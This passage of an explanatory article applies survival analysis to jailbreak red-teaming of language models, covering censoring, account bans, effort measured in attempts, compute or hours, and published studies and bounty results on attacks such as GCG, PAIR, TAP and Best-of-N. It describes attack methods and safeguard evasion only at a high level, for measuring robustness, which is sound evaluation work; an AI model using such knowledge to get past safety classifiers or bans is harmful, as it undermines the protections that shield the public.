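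Because n(j) − d(j) = n(j + 1), each term in the sum equals 1/n(j + 1) − 1/n(j). Neighbouring terms cancel again and leave 1/n(k + 1) − 1/N. Since n(k + 1) = N × S(k), this is (1 − S(k)) / (N × S(k)), and multiplying by S(k)² gives

Var = S(k) × (1 − S(k)) / N.

This is the binomial variance, the standard formula for the uncertainty of a percentage. (The derivation needs at least one surviving request, since Greenwood's formula otherwise divides by zero.)

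The eight requests from the first worked example can serve as a check. If the aborted run had continued to attempt 10 without a success, five requests instead of four would have been at risk at attempt 7. The estimate would be 6/8 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 4/8, which is the share of requests that survived. For the variance, Greenwood's formula gives 0.25 × (2/48 + 1/30 + 1/20) = 0.031, and the binomial formula gives 0.5 × 0.5/8 = 0.031.

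The result applies to both Topol and Talokar and colleagues, who all set the same limit of ten attempts for every request. A tester could draw their curves without knowing anything about censoring. Talokar and colleagues transform the scale before calculating confidence intervals, which keeps the bounds between 0 and 1, so their intervals differ slightly from the simplest binomial ones.

The treatment of censoring matters once some requests get fewer attempts than others. Suppose a tester has 100 requests and gives ten attempts to half of them, chosen by lot, and five to the rest. Within five attempts, 20 requests produce a jailbreak, ten in each half. Of the 40 remaining in the ten-attempt half, eight more produce one by attempt 10. Dividing all 28 successes by 100 gives 28%, but this treats the 40 requests that stopped after five attempts without a jailbreak as safe for all ten. Kaplan–Meier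 gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, because 80 of 100 requests survive the first five attempts and 32 of the 40 tested further survive the next five.

Assigning the budgets by lot matters because the 36% estimate would be too high if the tester had given the shorter budget to requests that looked hopeless. A budget in money can unintentionally produce the same bias. If resistant requests lead to longer, costlier conversations, the money runs out after fewer attempts.

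### Failures, abandoned runs and updates

Runs also end for unplanned reasons, and how to classify an ending depends partly on the outcome being studied. ACTT-1 measured recovery, so death was the competing event. The roles were reversed in *Risk factors for in-hospital mortality*, a Dutch study of COVID-19 patients that measured death. The table gives the usual classification of each ending in a red-team test and what would change it.

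| How the run ends | Usual classification | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget spent | Ordinary censoring | Resistant requests use up the budget in fewer attempts |
| Technical failure | Ordinary censoring | Harmful answers cause the failure |
| Attacker gives up | Informative censoring | The decision has nothing to do with the chance of success |
| Model updated | Ordinary censoring | The developer is reacting to the attacks in the test |
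| Account banned | Competing event | The question is what would happen without bans |

Failures of the judge may bias the results, although server failures are usually harmless. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to score 8,003 responses, and it refused to score 240 of them, most of which came from the most successful attack. A second model scored all 240 and classified 167 as jailbreaks. Counting these 240 responses as failed attacks would have lowered the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the defences.

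Leaving those responses out would have distorted the success rate much less, provided the analyst kept the attacks separate. For the most successful attack on the undefended model, 28 of 300 responses had no score. Counting them as failures gives a success rate of 66%, and leaving them out gives about 73%. Using the second judge's scores gives 74%. Within this one attack, the missing responses were therefore much like the others, as ordinary censoring requires. Pooling all the attacks first would have violated that requirement, because the weaker attacks mostly failed and seldom caused the judge to refuse.

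Another option is to treat a technical failure as a real result. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents on security tasks, counts six failures of a provider's service as failed tasks. This makes sense for a customer who wants the work done, since an unavailable model cannot do it, but less sense for jailbreaks, because an attacker whose connection drops can try again.

Attackers usually give up because they see little hope, so censoring their runs makes the model look weaker than it is. Giving up is easier to handle if it follows a written rule. The FAR.AI test first tried each variant on eight requests per risk area, and dropped it from that area unless it worked on at least four. Timm and colleagues counted the dropped variants as failures, which is not quite right either, since some might have passed the full test. But the rule makes it possible to calculate the size of this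 error, which can't be done when a person quits on a hunch. If the requests are independent, a variant that works on 75% of them has just under a 3% chance of being dropped.

If a developer updates a system in the middle of a test, the attacker has faced two different systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such a test. From May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response and the institute tested them again, with meetings about once a week. To estimate a survival curve for the May version, an analyst has to censor every unfinished run at the first change. That would be ordinary censoring if the update had come on a fixed schedule. But if the developer patches whatever attack seems close to working, the update cuts off the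 runs nearest to success, and the old version looks safer than it was.

The alternative is to treat the updates as part of the defence and let the runs continue. Clymer and colleagues propose an evaluation of this kind, in which the developer patches the model after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours. The resulting survival curve is for a model whose developer is watching and responding. This is closer to what a real attacker faces, but readers can learn little from it about any single version.

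Either approach requires a record of what changed and when. In *Beyond Success Rate*, the OpenAI account's verification status changed between two sets of GPT-5.6 runs, but the logs did not record the change. The paper reports both sets of results and does not attribute the difference between them to verification alone.

### Banned accounts

An account ban is the closest equivalent of a patient's death in a trial that measures recovery. Suppose 100 accounts each try to obtain a harmful answer. On the first attempt, 10 succeed, and the provider bans 40 of the other 90. On the second attempt, 10 of the remaining 50 succeed.

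| Attempt | Accounts at risk | First jailbreaks | Bans | Success so far, bans censored | Cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 28% | 20% |

If the analyst censors the bans, Kaplan–Meier gives a success rate of 1 − (90/100 × 40/50) = 28%. The cumulative incidence is 10/100 + 50/100 × 10/50 = 20%, which is the share of accounts that obtained an answer. Another 40% lost access, and the remaining 40% are still active without a success.

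As with the deaths in the recovery example, Kaplan–Meier adds successes that never happened, here for one in five of the 40 banned accounts. The 28% therefore estimates how often attackers would succeed if they could not be banned, assuming the banned ones resembled those who were left. The 20% is the success rate with bans in force. Both figures are useful, but a provider that publishes the 28% as the risk to its users' victims overstates that risk. Publishing the 20% as a measure of the model's own refusals overstates how well the model refuses, because the figure includes the effect of the bans.

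The banned accounts probably differ from the others. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* raises the same objection to censoring hospital patients at discharge, since doctors do not discharge patients at random. Providers do not ban accounts at random either. The banned attackers may have been clumsy, with little chance of success, or persistent and about to succeed. If 5% of them would have succeeded on the second attempt, the figure without bans would be 22%. If 50% would have, it would be 40%. The data alone show only that the figure lies between 20%, if none of the 40 would have succeeded, and 60%, if all would have.

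Unlike a patient who has died, a banned attacker can return. Suppose all 40 banned attackers open new accounts, and eight of them succeed on their next attempt. Then 28 of the 100 attackers have obtained an answer, but the success rate per account is still 20%, because the provider has seen 140 accounts. Banning an account only delays the attacker, for a time that depends on how hard it is to open another one.

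Evaluators often want to measure a model's other defences without the complication of account bans. OpenAI switched off bans for the UK AI Security Institute, which made the testing more efficient. According to OpenAI, finding a universal jailbreak that evaded all the safeguards towards the end of testing took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings in the monitoring system. A real attacker would probably have drawn attention and eventually lost the account. This is evidence that bans would have made a difference, but OpenAI gave neither the number of warnings nor when a ban would have come, so a reader cannot calculate a cumulative incidence.

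Clymer and colleagues propose a way to get both. In their main evaluation, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds time to their score, but lets them keep their accounts. A second red team estimates how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks that stop people from opening new accounts. Experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

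Recording these would-be bans also means the tester does not have to guess what banned accounts would have done. In the example, the tester would let the 40 accounts continue and count their successes on the second attempt. If 12 succeeded, the same data would give a success rate of 32% without bans and 20% with them. This works best with an automated attacker that does not react to the warnings. People who know they cannot lose their accounts may take more risks, so Clymer and colleagues keep a penalty for every would-be ban.

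A low cumulative incidence does not prove that enforcement is good. If the provider in the example had banned all 90 unsuccessful accounts after the first attempt, the figure would have stayed at 10%, but such a broad policy could also shut out many people with harmless questions. The share of ordinary users who lose their accounts should be reported alongside the cumulative incidence.

The safeguards that Clymer and colleagues describe include a temporary suspension before any ban, and many services limit how many messages a user can send per hour. Neither measure is a competing event, because neither makes a jailbreak impossible. If the attacker returns and carries on as before, the survival curve per attempt stays the same, and the delay appears only in a curve per hour or day. A suspension that outlasts the test censors the run, and this censoring is probably informative, since the provider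 suspended that account for a reason.

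## Should effort be counted in attempts, compute or hours of human work?

Red teams have measured effort in attempts, computation, money and hours of human work, and two models can swap places when the measure changes.

Suppose an automated attack succeeds on 10% of attempts against a small model and on 20% against a large one, independently each time. The first success takes ten attempts on average against the small model and five against the large one, so the small model looks twice as robust. But suppose an attempt uses one unit of computation on the small model and four on the large one. The first success then takes 10 units on average against the small model and 20 against the large one, so the large model looks twice as robust. The hazard ratio of the large model to the small one is 0.20/0.10 = 2 per attempt, and (0.20/4)/0.10 = 0.5 per unit of computation. If an attempt used the same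 amount of computation on both models, the hazard ratio would be 2 by either measure.

### Counting computation

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring effort in computation. They write that a success rate after a fixed number of queries treats all attacks as requiring equal effort, although the actual effort can differ by orders of magnitude. Security engineers rate a system by its work factor, the computing effort it takes to break in, and Ehghaghi and colleagues want a similar figure for language models. Their unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens (word fragments) takes about 2NL FLOPs, so a model with four billion parameters uses about two trillion (2 TFLOPs) on an answer of 250 tokens. The count does not depend on the hardware, and it measures the target's answers, the work of an attacking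 model and any search for a better prompt in the same unit.

One study ran three attacks on ten open models with up to eight billion parameters. JailBroken picks at random from eight fixed templates. PAIR has a second language model revise the prompt after each failure. GCG uses the target model's gradients to search for text to add to the request, and tests 128 candidate strings at every step. The study gave each attack up to ten steps on each of 200 harmful requests and repeated every test ten times. A count of attempts treats a GCG step and a JailBroken step as equal. Against the base version of Tulu 3, which has no safety training, GCG and JailBroken both succeeded on every request within ten steps, but GCG used 59.3 TFLOPs per request to succeed on half of them, while JailBroken used 9.2.

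The ranking of models can change too. Within ten attempts, the JailBroken attack succeeded on 86% of requests to Qwen3-4B and 90% of requests to the final version of Tulu 3, so Qwen looks slightly more robust. But the attack took 21.2 TFLOPs per request to succeed on half of the requests to Qwen and 25.7 to do so on Tulu, which makes Tulu look more robust. The switch from attempts to compute may not be the only cause of this reversal, because the success rates are measured at the tenth attempt and the compute figures at 50% success. Isolating the effect of the switch would also require the number of attempts the attack took to reach 50% success on each model.

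The absolute figures need some caution. Ehghaghi and colleagues' formula includes the judge, a model with eight billion parameters that reads about 2,000 tokens per verdict. By that formula, one verdict takes about 32 TFLOPs, more than the total they report for either model. They may have interpolated between budgets or counted the judging differently. Counting the judge as part of an attacker's effort is also debatable, since an attacker can read the answer. For an attack that uses little compute on a small model, the formula mostly measures the evaluator's effort.

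Measuring effort in compute also makes larger models look more resistant because they are larger. GCG needed 20 TFLOPs to succeed on half of the requests against the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 400 TFLOPs against the one with 7 billion. Part of that twentyfold increase reflects real resistance, because GCG's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. Part also comes from GCG running the target repeatedly, since each run of a larger model takes more computation. With JailBroken, the increase was only 2.8-fold, and the attack still succeeded on 94% of requests against the larger model.

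The computation an attack needs also varies by type of harm within one model. Against a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, JailBroken needed about five times as much computation to succeed on half of the harassment requests, the category that took the most, as on half of the cybercrime requests, the category that took the least. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that safety training data cover some kinds of harm much better than others. A single curve for the whole test set therefore depends on its mix of categories, and adding cybercrime requests could make the same model look weaker.

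The horizontal axis of the curves in Ehghaghi and colleagues shows the average computation used per request up to a given budget, and a request uses no more computation once it has produced a jailbreak. The curves are therefore not quite survival curves with computation in place of attempts. Suppose four of ten requests produce a jailbreak on the first attempt, one on the fifth and the rest never, and each attempt uses one unit of computation. The success rate reaches 50% at the fifth attempt, so the median wait is five units. The average computation used per request by that point is (4 × 1 + 6 × 5)/10 = 3.4 units, which is the kind of figure Ehghaghi and colleagues report. This average is useful for comparing how much computation attackers use, but it is less informative about how long a typical request takes to produce a jailbreak.

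### Counting calls to the model

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, prefer to count calls to the target, the model under attack. They argue that every attack through a public interface must call the target, while only some attacks use a second model or gradients. Providers limit the number of calls and may suspend accounts for suspicious ones, so the count also reflects how exposed the attacker is. Testers can count calls exactly, but outsiders generally can't calculate a closed model's FLOPs. He, Wen and colleagues also object that a FLOP total combines resources that an attacker can't exchange for one another. An attacker with plenty of hardware but only one account can run a helper model all night, but can't send unlimited messages to the target.

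Their rules close some of the gaps in how studies count attempts. Every independently generated response counts as one call, even when several arrive in a batch. Refusals, blocked responses and warm-up queries also count. Under these rules, the rewriting attack in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison would use up to 25 calls, not five. He and colleagues record calls to helper models and judges separately.

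One study compared 11 attacks on five models using 200 requests, with up to 100 calls per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, TAP, which explores a branching tree of prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls. Best-of-N, which sends random variations of the request, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. Giving each attack the same number of calls makes the comparison fair, but which attack does best can still depend on that number.

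He and colleagues also report the average number of calls per request, with each failure counted as the full 100. This is the restricted mean that Yin and colleagues calculated for recovery times in ACTT-1. Because a request needs call k + 1 only if the first k calls failed, the average for a budget of B calls is

S(0) + S(1) + … + S(B − 1),

where S(0) is 1. On Llama 3.1 8B, Best-of-N and another attack, Rainbow Teaming, both succeeded on 96.0% of requests within 100 calls, but they averaged 27.4 and 17.9 calls.

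Counting target calls also leaves out some of the effort. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites each prompt with a helper model before sending it, averaged only 3.9 target calls across the five models and succeeded on 98.7% of requests. Much of its work happens before the first call, since it may rewrite a prompt several times. On Llama 3.1 8B, it generally needed fewer target calls but more helper calls than PAIR or Rainbow Teaming to reach the same success rate. A single handwritten template succeeded on 62% of requests with one call each, but neither target calls nor helper calls include the time somebody spent writing it. He and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that call counts don't reflect length or price, and that their rules do not yet cover conversations of several turns.

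Results depend on the choice of attack, however effort is measured. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 54.5% of requests to GPT-4o and 71.0% of requests to gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, so GPT-4o looks more robust. With TAP, the figures were 85.0% and 22.5%, which reverses the ranking.

The two groups disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. Calls are the better measure for a hosted model, where the provider can see and limit them. If attackers run an open model on their own hardware, nobody limits their calls, and compute is the constraint. Someone testing an open model can report either measure by logging the number and length of all calls, including those to helper models, because FLOPs can be calculated from the lengths and the model sizes.

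Developers already measure effort in both attempts and compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots robustness against an attacker's budget of n attempts. It counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all n, so the plotted curve is S(n). For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. That figure shows the scale of the search, but calculating a rate of jailbreaks per GPU hour also requires the number found.

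### Hours and successes in a bounty programme

A human attacker may think for an hour between two prompts, and counting calls or FLOPs leaves out that hour. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) recorded working time as well as attempts when Anthropic tested four versions of its safeguards against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The safeguards are mainly classifiers, models that read a conversation and block it if it looks harmful.

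Participants received eight questions and had to find one strategy that made the protected model answer all of them in detail. The bounty grew with the number of questions answered, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. Language models graded each answer against key details taken from an unprotected model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues call a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on more than five of the eight questions, so the event is much harder to reach than a first harmful answer.

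Participants reported how long each attack took to develop. For the total hours, Cunningham and colleagues used activity logs divided into five-minute blocks. These may miss time spent thinking or working on another model, so the two kinds of hours are not fully comparable. The team counted attempts only from participants whose queries the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people using their access for something else. This filter seems sensible, but it could also exclude careful attackers who rarely set off the classifiers, and leaving out their failed attempts would make the success rate per attempt look higher than it was.

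The simplest estimate from such data is the number of successes d divided by the total hours T. If successes arrive at a constant rate r, the probability of the observed data is proportional to

r^d × e^(−rT),

which is largest at r = d/T. Participants who never succeed still add their hours to T, and in this way the estimate accounts for right-censoring. Say two red-teamers succeed after 10 and 30 hours, and three others stop without a success after 20, 40 and 100 hours. The rate is 2/200, or one success per 100 hours of work. Averaging only the two successful times would give 20 hours.

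In the test of Anthropic's final system, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours, made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. Its finder reported 30 hours of work, but the pooled rate is one success per 1,736 hours (0.58 per 1,000 hours) because it includes everyone else's work.

One success is very little to estimate a rate from. The usual margin of error treats the number of successes as a Poisson variable, which describes counts of events that occur independently at a constant rate. If the expected number is μ, the chance of no success is e^(−μ) and the chance of exactly one is μe^(−μ). The lower end of a 95% interval is the μ at which one or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

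1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ = 0.025.

The upper end is the μ at which one or none would happen only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ = 5.57.

One success in 1,000 hours is thus compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 successes per 1,000 hours, where the upper end is more than 200 times the lower. For one success in 1,736 hours, the range is 0.015 to 3.2 per 1,000 hours. More hours without more successes lower both ends of the range but leave the ratio between them the same.

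The same calculation works for attempts. The table applies it to the published counts for all four systems.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 3 to 21 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |

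Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust of the four. It has the lowest estimated rate, but all the intervals overlap. If the final system and the previous generation had the same true rate, the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two would be split, on average, in proportion to the attempts on each, and the final system would have one or none about 15% of the time. The improvement is plausible, but these counts alone don't establish it. The campaigns also differed in their rewards, half the questions and the models the safeguards protected.

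The exchange classifier and the two-stage system were practically tied per attempt, but the exchange classifier looks stronger when effort is counted in hours. Attackers who found a high-risk vulnerability in the two-stage system needed 33 hours on average, less than those who found one in the exchange classifier. These averages include only successful attackers, and the one for the exchange classifier is based on two discoveries.

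The shortest discovery time is even less reliable. The final system had the highest, at 30 hours, but it had only one discovery. If discovery times follow the same exponential distribution, the shortest of 13 will on average be a thirteenth of the mean. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such figures depend on how much testing each system received, and they rely mainly on the rate per attempt.

### The UK AI Security Institute's hours

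The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the time its own experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack worked, and the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Xander Davies of the institute, puts the effort at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

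The institute's tests in 2026 concentrated on cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for malicious cyber requests took six hours to develop. For Claude Fable 5, released in June, the institute developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws within a few hours, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. After about two days, it had extended the attack to tasks in which the model uses tools over several steps, but it did not complete any long malicious task. The waiting time for this model therefore depends heavily on which result counts as the event. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card.

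Each of these times is a single observation from one team. If two waits follow exponential distributions with the same mean, the chance that one is at least r times as long as the other is 2/(1 + r). For the roughly 40-fold difference between the first two systems, that is about 5%, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. The need for a new attack is separate evidence that the second system was harder to break. A difference between six and seven hours is uninformative by this standard, because two waits from the same exponential distribution differ by at least that ratio 92% of the time.

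The institute warns against ranking models by these times. It said that it tested Fable 5 in a compressed period with methods it had to adapt, and that the time involved did not measure relative robustness and was not directly comparable with its other tests. The series also has a gap because Anthropic did not give the institute its next model, Claude Fable 5.1, before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

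### Earlier knowledge, quitting and silence

The hours a government expert spends on an attack are a poor guide to how long an outsider would need. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards and let the testers read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. Anthropic showed government testers the scores its classifiers assigned, so they could see whether a change to an attack was helping. The testers also have experience from attacking earlier models. The institute expects a novice would have taken far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack on the second system in its report.

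Bounty results have the opposite weakness, because the best attackers may not take part. In the test of Anthropic's two-stage system, nobody in the bounty programme found a strategy that got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Experts outside the programme, however, found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort.

Fable 5's public bounty produced no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,000 hours and about 100,000 attempts. With no successes, the upper end of the Poisson interval is 3.7 jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. At that rate, five hours of work would produce one less than 2% of the time, yet the institute found its first jailbreak in a few hours. Either its testers were much faster than the bounty participants, or their jailbreak, which at first worked only on single questions, met an easier standard, or both. A rate per hour depends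 on the attackers as much as on the model, so a red team should publish a separate rate for each level of experience.

Pooling hours also assumes that an hour is worth the same whoever works it. A thousand people who each try for one hour add as many hours to the total as ten people who each work for a hundred, but they will probably find fewer universal jailbreaks if finding one usually takes days.

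Quitting can change the rate of jailbreaks per hour of work even when nobody's skill changes. Suppose 50 skilled participants each find one jailbreak per 100 hours on average, and 50 beginners never find any. If all 100 work for 20 hours and continue after a success, they can expect 10 jailbreaks in 2,000 hours, or 5 per 1,000 hours. If the beginners get discouraged and quit after four hours, the group can expect the same 10 jailbreaks in only 1,200 hours, or 8.3 per 1,000 hours. If instead the skilled participants leave after four hours for better-paid work and the beginners stay, the group can expect 2 jailbreaks in 1,200 hours, or 1.7 per 1,000 hours.

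Participants quitting early is informative censoring, and the direction of the bias depends on who leaves. A published total of hours doesn't show this. Recording when each participant started and stopped would help, as would asking people why they left. Paying participants for a fixed number of hours, with a bonus for success, would remove much of the incentive to quit early.

Participants may also delay reporting what they have found. Anthropic's bounty paid more for strategies that answered more questions and, in the later campaigns, for more detailed answers. Someone whose attack works on six questions has a reason to improve it before reporting it, and any such delay makes the recorded discovery time too long. Others might save an attack for a later campaign, sell it or announce it themselves for publicity. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic disputed a jailbreak that someone claimed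 shortly after Fable 5's launch. The report gives no sign that the person had withheld it during the bounty, but the bounty's count does not include jailbreaks announced in public.

If each finder reports with probability q, independently of the others, the number of reports still follows a Poisson distribution, but its mean is q times the mean number of successes. With one report in 1,000 hours and q = 0.5, the estimated true rate is 2 per 1,000 hours, and the interval runs from 0.05 to 11. A developer can't estimate q from the reports alone, but if it keeps logs of the test, it can run its judge on every response, including those that participants never submitted, to look for unreported successes.

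## What have published survival analyses of language models found?

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 have used survival analysis to measure how long language models resist repeated attacks or objections. Topol and Talokar et al. each count attempts until the first jailbreak. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, count the rounds of conversation until a model abandons a correct answer because the user keeps objecting. For jailbreaks, survival methods have so far mostly led to the same conclusions as plain success rates, with the main exception concerning the language of the attack.

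### Sixty prompts, up to ten times each

Topol drew 60 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with 20 each from the misinformation, illegal activities and general harm categories. The three target models have three to four billion parameters each and ran on a laptop. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged the responses on a five-level scale. The top two levels counted as jailbreaks, so responses that refused the final goal but supplied usable steps towards it also counted. In a separate check, this judge agreed with human labels on 76.5% of 749 responses.

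Each attempt sent the same prompt in a new conversation, so the ten responses could differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the responses would have been nearly identical. Topol does not state the temperature but ran the models with a program called Ollama. Nguyen and colleagues give Ollama's default as 0.8, which is high enough for a repeated prompt to get different answers.

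The table gives the results for all 60 prompts. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Model | Prompts jailbroken | S(5) | S(10) | Published median time | Kaplan–Meier median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6 | more than 10 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 | more than 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 31 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2 | between 6 and 10 |

Phi-3 was clearly the easiest of the three models to jailbreak. It complied with 16 of the 20 misinformation prompts, which accounted for just over half of its jailbreaks. Llama complied with one of the 20 and Qwen with three.

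Topol compared the curves with log-rank tests. At each attempt, this test pools both models' jailbreaks and calculates how many each model would have had if their hazards were equal. It then adds up the differences between the actual and expected numbers. The statistic was 24.9 for Llama against Phi-3 and 31.2 for Qwen against Phi-3 (both p < 0.0001), but 0.49 for Llama against Qwen (p = 0.48).

An ordinary chi-squared test, which compares only the success rates after ten attempts, gives 24.4, 29.4 and 0.4 for the same three pairs, so the timing of the jailbreaks added almost nothing to the comparison. The result for Llama and Qwen doesn't show that they are equally robust, because with only six and four jailbreaks, the 95% intervals for their success rates run from 4% to 21% and from 2% to 16%.

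The tests within single categories use even fewer events. Topol reports that Qwen was significantly more resistant than Llama to the general-harm prompts (p = 0.037), where Llama had four jailbreaks and Qwen had none. But if the two models were equally vulnerable, all four jailbreaks would occur on the same model about 11% of the time. The log-rank p-value relies on an approximation that works poorly with so few events.

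Some of the paper's practical advice doesn't follow from the data. Topol suggests resetting the conversation during the first six attempts, when Phi-3's hazard is highest, but every attempt already started in a new conversation. The paper also suggests that Phi-3 might suit brief, monitored use because its hazard falls quickly, but a hazard can fall simply because the easiest prompts succeed first. Brief use also offers little protection, since Phi-3 complied with 26 of the 60 prompts within five attempts, compared with five for Llama and two for Qwen.

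### Medians that leave out the resistant requests

The published median time for Llama is two attempts, although 90% of the prompts never produced a jailbreak. A survival curve has to fall to one half to give a median, and Llama's never drops below 0.90, so two must be the median among only the six prompts that succeeded. Similarly, Llama complied with one of the 20 misinformation prompts, and the published median of seven for that category must be the attempt at which that one jailbreak happened.

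According to a note in Topol's table, a dash marks rows in which more than half of the prompts were censored. Nine of the twelve rows meet that condition, but the only one with a dash is the row in which Qwen was never jailbroken.

Phi-3's published median, again two attempts, also needs correcting, even though more than half of its prompts eventually led to a jailbreak. Its survival curve is still at 0.57 after five attempts and ends at 0.48, so it crosses 0.5 between the sixth attempt and the tenth. Read as an ordinary median, the published figure would mean that half of the prompts work within two attempts, but reaching half takes at least six.

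When fewer than half of the prompts produce a jailbreak, a tester can report an earlier percentile instead of the median. The number of attempts until 10% of the prompts had produced a jailbreak was one for Phi-3 and seven for Llama, and Qwen did not reach 10% within its ten attempts. These figures rank the models in the same order as their success rates, whereas the published medians put Phi-3 level with Llama.

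Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, report a similar statistic, which they call queries-to-first-success. They collected 100 responses to each of 100 requests. If k of the 100 responses to a request are jailbreaks and their order is random, the first one comes on average at position

(100 + 1)/(k + 1).

When k of 100 attempts succeed, the successes divide the 100 − k failures into k + 1 stretches of equal average length, and the first success comes right after the first stretch. The average position of the first success is therefore 50.5 with one success and 11.2 with eight. Zhang and colleagues then take the median over the requests that had at least one success. They say so and report the success rate next to the median, so readers can see what the median leaves out.

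The median number of queries can be badly misleading without the success rate. One attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 93% of requests under one defence and 6% under another, but the median was 2.8 queries in both cases. The median can also reverse the ranking of two models. Under a single defence, the same attack succeeded on 67% of requests to the 8B model, with a median of 20.2 queries, and on 22% of requests to Llama 3.3 70B, with a median of 11.2. Judged by the median alone, the 70B model appears almost twice as quick to jailbreak, although the attack failed on it far more often.

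This happens because the median leaves out requests that yield no jailbreak in 100 tries, while a request that yields one is included with a wait of 50.5 tries. A model that blocks all but the easiest requests therefore gets a short median. Including every request puts the models in the right order. The 8B model's success rate was 28% after ten queries and 67% after 100, so its median wait is between ten and 100 queries. The 70B model's median is more than 100.

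### Ten planned attacks on each task

In a study presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Talokar and colleagues used an automated attacker called STING. It tried up to ten strategies on each of 176 prompt instances and stopped at the first success. A strategy succeeded only if the agent completed every step of the plan. The target models ran at a temperature of zero where possible, so the attempts differ because of the strategies used, unlike Topol's, which differ only by chance.

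In English, the attacker succeeded on about 85% of instances against Qwen3-Next, 68% against DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% against Gemini 3 Flash, 44% against GPT-5.1 and 29% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five models date from late 2025. Talokar and colleagues plot a discovery curve, Dis(s), which equals ASR@s here because every instance had the same limit.

To summarize a curve in one number, they propose the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, or RMJD. It is the sum of the discovery curve over all budgets up to the limit B:

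RMJD(B) = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(B).

The imaginary models A and B both had an ASR@10 of 60%. Model A was only ever jailbroken on the first attempt, so its curve is 0.6 at all ten budgets and its RMJD is 6. Model B was only ever jailbroken on the tenth, so its curve is zero until the last budget and its RMJD is 0.6.

Dividing RMJD by B gives the average success rate over all budgets from one to B, which is 60% for model A and 6% for model B. An attacker could expect this success rate if their budget were equally likely to be any whole number from one to ten.

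The calculation also works when some runs break off early. For the eight requests in the first worked example, one of which aborted after attempt 4, the Kaplan–Meier curve gives

RMJD(10) = 2 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.375 + 4 × 0.531 = 4.1.

RMJD is closely related to the average number of recovered days that McCaw and colleagues calculated for ACTT-1. A request first jailbroken at attempt 7 of 10 contributes four, because attempt 7 itself counts. RMJD also carries nearly the same information as the restricted mean number of attempts, since the two always sum to B + Dis(B). Model A averages 4.6 attempts and model B averages 10, and adding each model's RMJD to its average gives 10.6 for both.

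Models with the same RMJD can respond very differently to repeated attempts. A model that is jailbroken on 30% of requests at the first attempt and on none later has an RMJD of 3, and so does a model that is jailbroken on 60% of requests, all at the sixth attempt. A provider worried about persistent attackers would much prefer the first model, because its total stays at 30%. RMJD also depends on the limit, so a figure for ten strategies can't be compared with a figure for five.

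In this study, RMJD ranked the five models in the same order as their success rates. This was to be expected, because Talokar and colleagues found the same order at every number of strategies, and a discovery curve that lies above another throughout also has a larger sum. RMJD would be more useful for curves that cross, as those of TAP and Best-of-N did in He and colleagues' comparison of attacks.

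### Does the language of the attack matter?

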